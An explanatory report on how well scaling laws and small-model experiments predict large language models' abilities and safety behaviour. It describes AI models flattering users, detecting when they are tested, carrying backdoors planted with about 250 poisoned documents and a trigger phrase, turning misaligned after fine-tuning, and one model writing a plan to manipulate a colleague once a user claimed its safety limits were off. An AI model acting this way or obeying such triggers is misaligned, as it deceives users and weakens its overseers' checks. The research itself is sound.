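A law can fit small models well and still lead a developer to build the wrong large one. Kaplan and colleagues used their results to work out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the two recommendations are

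$$100^{0.73}\approx 29 \quad\text{and}\quad 100^{0.5}=10$$

times as many parameters, with about 3.5 and 10 times as much data.

Developers had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the later estimate, models of that size needed more than ten times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the error to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that the last steps make fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their models and took some of their measurements partway through. A model measured partway through hasn't had those fine adjustments yet, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there.

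That made short training runs look worse than they were. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it favoured small models that trained for longer, and it faded as runs approached their full length. With more compute, the best model size therefore seemed to grow quickly and the best amount of data slowly. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found that the choice made little difference "at convergence", when a model has almost stopped improving. But they advised stopping training well before that point.

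Model size also mattered. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those Hoffmann and colleagues trained had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the line relating compute to the best achievable loss bends slightly, so extrapolating from the smallest models gives a different optimum than extrapolating from larger ones.

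Later researchers found more causes, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) list in *Small-Scale Experiments*. One is whether a model's size should include its embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can process. Kaplan and colleagues left it out. One of their smallest models had about 390,000 parameters by their count, but its embedding had another 6.4 million, so including it makes the total 17 times as large. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the embedding adds only about 5%.

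To test their estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues first trained two models on 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The team then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The loss figures below are calculated by putting each model's size and amount of training data into the fitted formula.

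| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurt its performance a little, but its extra training data helped much more. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The predicted gap in loss between the two models is less than 3%, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability.

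The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and a slightly different mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the change of optimiser helps by itself, so it probably accounts for some of Chinchilla's lead. They also compared only two large models. Still, the result agrees with the controlled test at 10²¹ FLOP, and a model a quarter of the size would have been unlikely to win so widely if the older advice had been right.

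The corrected law also has an extrapolation problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Despite these similar exponents, the first method recommends 216 trillion tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters, while the third recommends 1,426 trillion. The reported range for the third method's exponent is 0.001 wide, compared with 0.072 for the second. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partially reconstructed the original data, disputes the reported confidence intervals. The advice to add data along with parameters is much better supported than any exact figure for a model far larger than those tested.

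### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A developer couldn't work out what a model can do from even a perfect forecast of its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones as emergent, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

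If this is right, a developer could test all its small models, find no sign of a dangerous skill, and then train a large model that has it. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score the tests. According to the survey, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

For example, consider a ten-step task where one mistake ruins the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

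| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose these rows are six models of increasing size. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first would probably solve none and the second about three, so both would seem to lack the ability. The fifth and sixth would solve 60 and 90. But the success rate on each step rises by 20 points between the first two models and by only four between the last two. A tester who scored each step would have seen steady progress from the beginning.

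If a small model scores zero on a whole task, partial credit may still show how close it is to completing it. ExploitBench, for example, gives credit for each step towards an exploit.

But the jump in the right-hand column is real and important for anyone who needs the whole task done. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth step does much less damage than one that succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives a reason to hope that developers can predict such a jump if they measure the right thing in advance.

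The explanation also takes the steady rise in accuracy on each step as given, but a developer still has to forecast that rise. Real steps aren't independent either, since a model that misunderstands a problem may get all of them wrong.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a small model puts a probability of 30% on the right answer and 25%, 25% and 20% on three wrong ones, so it picks the right answer. A larger model puts 40% on the right answer but 45% on one of the wrong ones, so it picks the wrong answer. The score falls from one to zero even though the probability of the right answer has risen. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

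Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, reports that when researchers train models of the same size from different random starting points, some can learn a skill while others don't. As size increases, more runs may learn the skill, so the average rises gradually even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. A developer that trains its flagship only once could at best predict the chance that it will have the skill. The survey also describes abrupt reorganisations inside models, which a smoother scoring rule wouldn't remove.

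Both sides are therefore partly right. All-or-nothing scoring makes many gradual improvements look sudden, and some abilities are hard to forecast under any scoring rule researchers have tried. The harder problem in practice is telling which kind a given ability is before the large model exists.

### How often do test scores follow a trend?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) showed a close fit between loss and task performance after a simple mathematical transformation, the kind of trend that researchers can extend to larger models.

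The other 28 went wrong in different ways. On some, performance fell as loss improved, or alternately rose and fell. Others showed a trend that was too noisy, or no trend. On the rest, performance stayed flat and then rose sharply. These were well-known tests, so the problem isn't limited to obscure or badly chosen ones.

The trend also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which text was used to measure loss. Researchers often compare models trained on different collections of text by measuring their loss on a third, shared collection. Lourie and colleagues found that one training collection looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster could therefore favor either collection, depending on a choice unrelated to CoQA.

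They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects, and three followed different trends in each. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but improved steadily in the second. One difference between the projects was the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because all the models had similar losses. A trend did appear in the first project, which covered a wider range of losses.

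The BoolQ result is a reason not to treat 39% as a general rate. Some tasks may look irregular because the models tested were too small or too alike, and a wider range might reveal a pattern. The two projects may also share biases, as Lourie and colleagues point out, and better methods may fix some of the failures. But a developer with a new test in 2026 is in the same position, with a few small models, an unclear trend and no way to know whether a larger range would help.

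Newer methods have reduced the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of publicly available models. The network forecasts a model's later accuracy from how its accuracy has changed so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and families of models that were absent from its training data.

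That is a real improvement, although an average can hide a few large misses, such as a failure to predict a sudden new ability. Two points can also decide a safety rating. GPT-6 Luna scored 38.6% on TroubleshootingBench, 2.2 points above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. With a forecast whose typical error was two points, OpenAI couldn't have predicted with any confidence which side of the threshold Luna would fall on.

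### Can small models pick the best data?

Developers often need to know only which of two options will produce the better large model, and a forecast can rank the two correctly even if it gets both scores wrong. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran the largest open test of such rankings for training data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text that differed in their sources and filtering. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for 1,050 models in total, although they stopped many of the repeat runs early.

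They then compared every pair of collections. If the small model trained on collection X beat the one trained on Y, they predicted that X would also win at 1 billion parameters, on an average of ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the winner correctly about 80% of the time. Since Magnusson and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, such a model needs only about 2% of the large model's compute:

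$$\left(\frac{150\text{ million}}{1\text{ billion}}\right)^2\approx 0.02.$$

This is a useful guide that takes little compute, since a coin flip would be right only half the time. It still gets about 60 of the 300 possible pairs wrong. Many of those mistakes are probably between collections of similar quality, where the wrong choice matters little, because even two large models trained on the same data could differ by a couple of points.

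Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models of several sizes and extrapolated to the largest. In principle this should work better than comparing collections at a single model size, because only a scaling law can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. But none of the eight versions they tried gave better decisions than the single-size comparison for the same compute. The extra information apparently didn't make up for the noise in the fitted curves.

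How well small models predicted the results depended heavily on the test. Very small models could rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but BoolQ was hard to predict until the models were almost as big as the target. Changing the scoring method also helped, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would suggest. On two programming tests, the small models almost never produced a working answer, so their pass rates were useless for ranking. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, they predicted about 80% of the winners.

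The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests. It worked there only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by probability, so they were no longer predicting whether the large models would get the answers right. A smoother measure can therefore improve some forecasts but not others, even for skills as closely related as programming and mathematics.

Rankings also have limited use in safety work. A developer can use them to decide which data to buy, but a High or Critical rating depends on how capable the finished model is, and the better of two candidates can be above or below a threshold.

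### When the best design changes with size

A developer that compares designs at a small size assumes the best one will still be best at a larger size. Kaplan and colleagues gave some support for this. They worked mostly with transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss when the number of parameters stayed the same. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

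The assumption is less safe for larger changes. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including the standard transformer and several variants and rivals, and found that the best one could change with scale. A design with a higher loss at small sizes can overtake another if it improves faster as it grows. Small models will reveal this only if the researcher tests several sizes and the designs' loss curves have already begun to converge.

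A 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues suggests that many small experiments fail for the simpler reason that researchers don't tune the models properly. Settings such as the learning rate affect how well a model trains, and small models are much more sensitive to them than larger ones. Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million.

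This has a large effect on how many attempts a researcher needs. With four random attempts, the chance that at least one comes close is

$$1-(1-0.079)^4\approx 28\%$$

for the smaller models and 73% for the larger ones. The smaller models need 16 attempts to reach the same 73%. A researcher who gives every size the same few attempts will therefore make the smallest models look worse than they really are, and may overestimate how much size helps.

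The experiments match this arithmetic. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They fitted that law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. It worked well over that range, which contradicts earlier claims that such small models follow no reliable law.

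Tuning hundreds of small models is practical because training compute falls quickly with model size. When data grows in step with parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. This also helps explain OpenAI's success with GPT-4. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales, and fitted its curve to models trained the same way. Few outside researchers could have been as thorough in 2023.

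Even with good tuning, predictions are less reliable for models much larger than those tested. Lourie and colleagues repeated their estimate with separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The resulting curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because each gave a different value for the loss that remains at infinite size. That constant makes up most of the predicted loss for very large models, and it is hard to estimate from small ones.

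Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The original design puts these layers after each main operation (post-norm), while most later models put them before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer using models with no more than 134 million parameters, and their experiments took as much compute in total as a handful of runs at 1 billion.

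But the answer depended on whether both designs approach the same final loss at infinite size, which the data couldn't settle. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead. If each can have its own final loss, the fitted curves cross beyond the tested sizes and post-norm wins. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm because it was ahead at every size where they trusted the curves, and because post-norm was harder to tune. That is a sensible engineering judgement, but it relies on much more than the extrapolation.

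The method also works only while the training data stays the same. Researchers can use loss to compare designs because models trained on the same text tend to have similar abilities when their loss is equal. Developers usually change both the data and the design between generations, which limits how much they can learn about the next flagship from a study like this.

### Why Luna can't be used to forecast Astra

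The models in these studies differ from the smaller models that companies sell. To derive a scaling law, a researcher trains a series of models in the same way, changing only their size and the amount of data. Outsiders get no such controlled series from a commercial family. A developer may distil its smaller models from a larger one or give them a different mix of training, and it may release them weeks after the flagship.

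To fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, an outsider would have to estimate five constants from three models, without knowing how many parameters any of them has or how many tokens it was trained on.

Training after the main run makes prediction even harder. This stage includes most of the work on reasoning and following instructions, and it can bring out abilities that the main run left hidden. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar training compute vary widely in performance for this reason. It therefore estimates the scores that the best models reach with a given amount of compute, rather than a typical score. This is closer to what safety teams need to know, because they have to plan for a model that someone has trained and prompted well. But the estimate depends on the methods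 developers have used so far, and a better method could raise the best scores without more compute in the main run.

GPT-6 Luna scored zero on recently disclosed software flaws, and no outsider could have forecast from that score that Astra would reach 31.5%. OpenAI is better placed to make such a forecast because it can train a series of small models for the purpose and score them on partial progress. If it published the forecast beside the result, as it did for GPT-4, readers of a system card could see whether a new flagship was more capable than OpenAI expected.

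## Do safety findings on small models hold for large ones?

Researchers outside the big AI companies mostly study safety on small open-weight models, because they can train and modify these cheaply and examine their internals. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this research's findings about model size. Most of the studies it covers compare only two to five sizes or mix unrelated model families, and many include no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

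Some safety problems get worse as models get larger, some get better, and a few reverse their trend at some point. A developer that wants to apply a small-model result to its flagship therefore needs evidence of how that particular problem changes with size.

### Sycophancy

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) measured sycophancy in PaLM, a family of Google models, by counting how often an answer matched an opinion the user had stated. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions also increased sycophancy at every size. The tests came from a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, who had found that training on human feedback increased sycophancy in Anthropic's internal models, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

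Later studies of factual questions, however, mostly found less sycophancy in larger models. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested whether models stuck to their answers to medical questions under pressure. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, sycophancy fell as the models grew and settled near zero above 14 billion parameters.

Small models can also look more sycophantic than they are, because they change their answers erratically. If a model switches at random on 30% of four-choice questions, it will switch to the user's suggestion on 10% of all the questions by chance, since the suggestion is one of three other answers. The medical study adjusts for such switches, and the adjustment matters most for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

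*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found less sycophancy in larger models, across several families. But when larger models changed an answer, their confidence tended to rise more, even if the original answer was correct. Their mistakes may therefore be rarer but harder for users to notice.

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Larger models have more factual knowledge, which helps them resist a user who gets a fact wrong but helps less on matters of opinion. The models also come from different years, and developers may have changed how they train against flattery. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) suggests that the effect of size can reverse between generations. In Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, scoring 1.94 to Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, Flash was more sycophantic, scoring 1.53 to Pro's 1.46. A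 change in Google's training might explain the reversal, but outsiders can't confirm it.

| Models | Parameters | Type of test | Sycophancy in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 to 540 billion | Opinions | Higher |
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 to 235 billion | Medical questions | Lower |
| Llama 3 | 1 to 70 billion | Medical questions | Lower, but a weaker trend |
| Gemini 2.5 | Unpublished | Sycophancy audit | Higher |
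| Gemini 3.0 | Unpublished | Sycophancy audit | Slightly lower |

Models of about the same size can behave differently, so size is a poor guide to behavior. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt affect a model's answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least sensitive model tested, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Recognising a test

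Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside models. They recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that resembled tests and prompts that resembled ordinary use, then used the difference to build a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two apart. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

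Across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the probes' scores moved further from 0.5 as model size increased. Chaudhary and colleagues described this as a power law that could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The evidence for a scaling law is thin. The paper excludes the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, on the suspicion that they had seen some of the test material in training. It reports results for 15 models but lists only ten outside the Qwen family. Of the four remaining families, only Google's Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model was an outlier.

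The scoring also makes the trend harder to interpret. Chaudhary and colleagues measured distance from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUROC of 0.2, from a probe that ranks the prompts backwards, counts as much as one of 0.8. They also reported the score of each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and ordinary use in all six open models it examined, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. The best probe for each model distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.7. Researchers can therefore study evaluation awareness in fairly small models. But the probes detect only this internal difference, which a model may not act on or mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 said more often than the larger Opus 4.1 that it suspected it was being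 tested, so this behavior does not simply increase with model size.

### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents this takes.

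The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained each combination from three random starting points and did some extra runs on half or double the data, for a total of 72 models.

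A backdoor worked if the trigger made a model produce gibberish while its other answers stayed normal. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the number needed would be:

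| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 250 |

Getting 155,000 documents into a training set is much harder than getting in 250. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

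An earlier experiment could not have exposed the mistake because its researchers trained models of every size on the same amount of text. This meant 0.1% of the data was always the same number of documents, so nobody could tell whether the percentage or the number mattered. Souly and colleagues separated the two by varying the amount of clean data. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution from additional clean data.

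The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

It's less certain that a backdoor from pre-training would survive in a finished flagship. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic safety training and tested only simple behaviours. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not insert theirs during pre-training. The two studies give developers of large models good reason to screen their data, although neither followed an attack from a poisoned web page to a released product.

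### Problems that small models may not show

Some harmful behaviour is hard to find in small models. One example is emergent misalignment, the malicious behaviour that Evans reported in GPT-4.1 after the model was fine-tuned on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

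Severity had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. If that figure covers only the 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.90, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. The concentration in two families also makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training. But the result is a clear reason not to assume that a fine-tuning method that caused no problem in a small model would cause none in a flagship.

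The remedy, stopping training early, may be easier to transfer to large models. The models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the performance on that task. A developer could check a large model during fine-tuning and stop when its behaviour starts to change.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that larger Gemma 3 models generally gave unsafe answers more often. The rate was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. In one example, a user claimed to have disabled the model's safety limits and asked how to pressure a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake. The smallest model refused, while the largest gave a disclaimer and then wrote a detailed plan for manipulating the colleague, including what to say.

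Larger models can also look safer simply because they are more able. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning physical tasks. It treats the rate of safe, workable plans as roughly the product of two quantities:

$$\text{safe plans}\approx\text{planning ability}\times\text{safety awareness}.$$

Suppose a small model produces workable plans 20% of the time and has a safety-awareness score of 45%. Its rate of safe plans is about 9%. A larger model with 80% workable plans and a score of 50% has a safe-plan rate of 40%. That rate is more than four times the small model's, although the larger model's safety-awareness score is only five percentage points higher.

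The real models followed this pattern. Their safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of size, and their overall safety rate rose less than half as fast as their planning ability. A report that gave only the overall rate would make the larger models seem much more safety-aware than they are.

### When a trend reverses

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11 tasks. They tested models from several developers, trained with roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not use them to tune their entries.

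In one task, models are asked what a beagle is *not* a type of and must choose between dog and pigeon. Small models answer more or less at random. Larger ones recognise the link between beagles and dogs but miss the word "not", so they choose dog. They are answering an easier question, what a beagle *is* a type of, which McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task. A model that has learned to answer the easier question can do worse than one that guesses.

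Inverse scaling can also happen because a model relies too much on familiar text, copies human errors or follows misleading examples in the prompt. Training it to follow instructions doesn't always help. In one contest task, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Performance fell more steeply with size in some model families trained with human feedback.

These trends don't always continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Performance declined steadily as models grew on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that the largest models could ignore the distractor and answer the real question.

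The problem can persist after a recovery. On several of the six tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped trends.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's prompt-injection task, a model had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, because the smallest models couldn't do even the basic task. It then declined as models got better at following instructions, including the one they were supposed to ignore. A tester who had only the smaller models would have predicted continued improvement.

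Newer models still show some inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested four families of models that handle images. It found 13 combinations of task and dataset on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of the families. Combining several views of a scene was a problem in all four. But a task could qualify because of individual pairs of models, even if performance didn't fall with every increase in size. Like the contest, the study shows that such failures exist but not how common they are across all the tasks a flagship performs.

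### Resistance to attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models resist attacks better. It used ten models from Pythia, an open research series, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The main attack adds ten tokens to a prompt and keeps adjusting them to make the model fail.

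Before models were trained to resist attacks, the effect of size on their vulnerability depended on the task. When Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of words, larger models were not clearly more resistant.

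Results were more consistent after adversarial training, in which a model trains on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, although each example took more computing power. Howe and colleagues think this also explains why larger Qwen chat models, which had already had safety training, refused harmful requests more reliably under attack.

A defence that works against one attack may fail against another. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack text added at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the text inserted about 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, models of every size failed to resist reliably. Experiments on small models would therefore have underestimated the defence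 against text near the end, but correctly shown that it was unreliable against text at the beginning.

At every model size tested, attacks also succeeded more often when both attackers and defenders doubled their computing power. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but nobody can tell from models of this size whether a flagship has reached that point.

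### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models can make the same number of mistakes in different ways. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these patterns with a standard formula:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers change between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It can rise even while a model becomes both more accurate and less erratic, as in this hypothetical case:

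| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% |

The larger model's variance has halved, but its bias has fallen even faster.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, taking at least 30 samples per question. As the models got larger, incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it consistently.

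The length of a model's reasoning predicted incoherence better than the model's size did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause accidents more often by making unpredictable errors than by steadily pursuing a bad goal. This is plausible for difficult tasks like those they tested, but exam questions with known answers are weak evidence about a flagship's goals. Hägele and colleagues also warn that a badly specified training objective could produce consistent errors that come to dominate as models improve.

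The study gives a practical reason to test models repeatedly. One run can't show whether a failure is consistent, and it may not include a rare destructive action. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but it can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted.

### Why model families make poor experiments

Models in an open-weight family, like those in a commercial one, often differ in more than size. For example, safety training may have changed a smaller model to a different degree than a larger one.

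*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied when five Qwen models and three Llama models give in to a user who disputes a correct answer. One effect appeared suddenly in the larger Qwen models but built up gradually in Llama, so a trend from either family could be misleading about the other. The three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, also share a parent, so they probably differ less than three independently trained models would.

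Pythia is better suited to experiments because its models have a consistent design and use the same public data. But each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from about 21,000 for the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters before Howe and colleagues adapted it, to about 25 for the largest. Souly and colleagues kept the ratio near 20, so they trained their larger models on much more text. Neither design can hold both the amount of data and the ratio constant. Researchers who want to separate the effects of data and size have to vary the two independently, as Souly and colleagues did with their two smallest models.

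Researchers can separate the effects of post-training and size in a similar way. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training, on forecasting simulated epidemics that grow and then crash. At the longest forecasting distance, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they did more harm than either alone. Comparing only the post-trained models would have mixed the two effects. The study can't show a trend across many sizes because it includes only two.

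*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) is a broader study, covering 56 open models from six families and 13 ways of pressuring them. It first checks that a model knows the answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't count as sycophancy. Its models have at most 32 billion parameters, still far fewer than a flagship has.

A clean comparison would require training models of several sizes with the same design, data sources and post-training, and repeating at least some runs from different random starting points. Testers would then give every model the same prompts and reasoning limits, measure ability separately from behaviour, and test each model before and after post-training. They should also decide in advance which models to include, so that they can't drop a family because it breaks the expected trend. Few outsiders could afford to do this with models near flagship size, but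 a developer could do much of it while preparing a release.

### What developers can use from small-model research

Small models are most useful for finding causes and developing methods. In the poisoning experiments, researchers trained 72 small models and identified a mistaken assumption. Training that many flagships to test it would hardly have been practical. Studies of distractor tasks and adversarial training also explain how failures arise and give developers ideas to try on larger models.

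Small models can also help developers choose training data, as *DataDecide* showed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the data had similar effects on the loss of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, even though the smaller model used 175 times less computing power. How closely the effects matched again depended on the test, so a developer would need to check the match for the behaviour it cares about.

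Small models also show promise for predicting how well safety probes will work on larger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families and fitted formulas to the smallest models in each family. In 72% of cases, the formulas predicted the next larger model's probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, to within 0.02. These predictions can help a safety team decide how much labelled data to collect, but they don't cover how often the larger model will misbehave.

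Assuming that a flagship shares a small model's good safety results is more dangerous than assuming it shares the bad ones. If a developer wrongly concludes from small-model results that 250 poisoned documents could compromise its flagship, it spends money on unnecessary data checks. If it finds no emergent misalignment in a small model and skips the test on its flagship, customers could discover any misalignment before the developer does.

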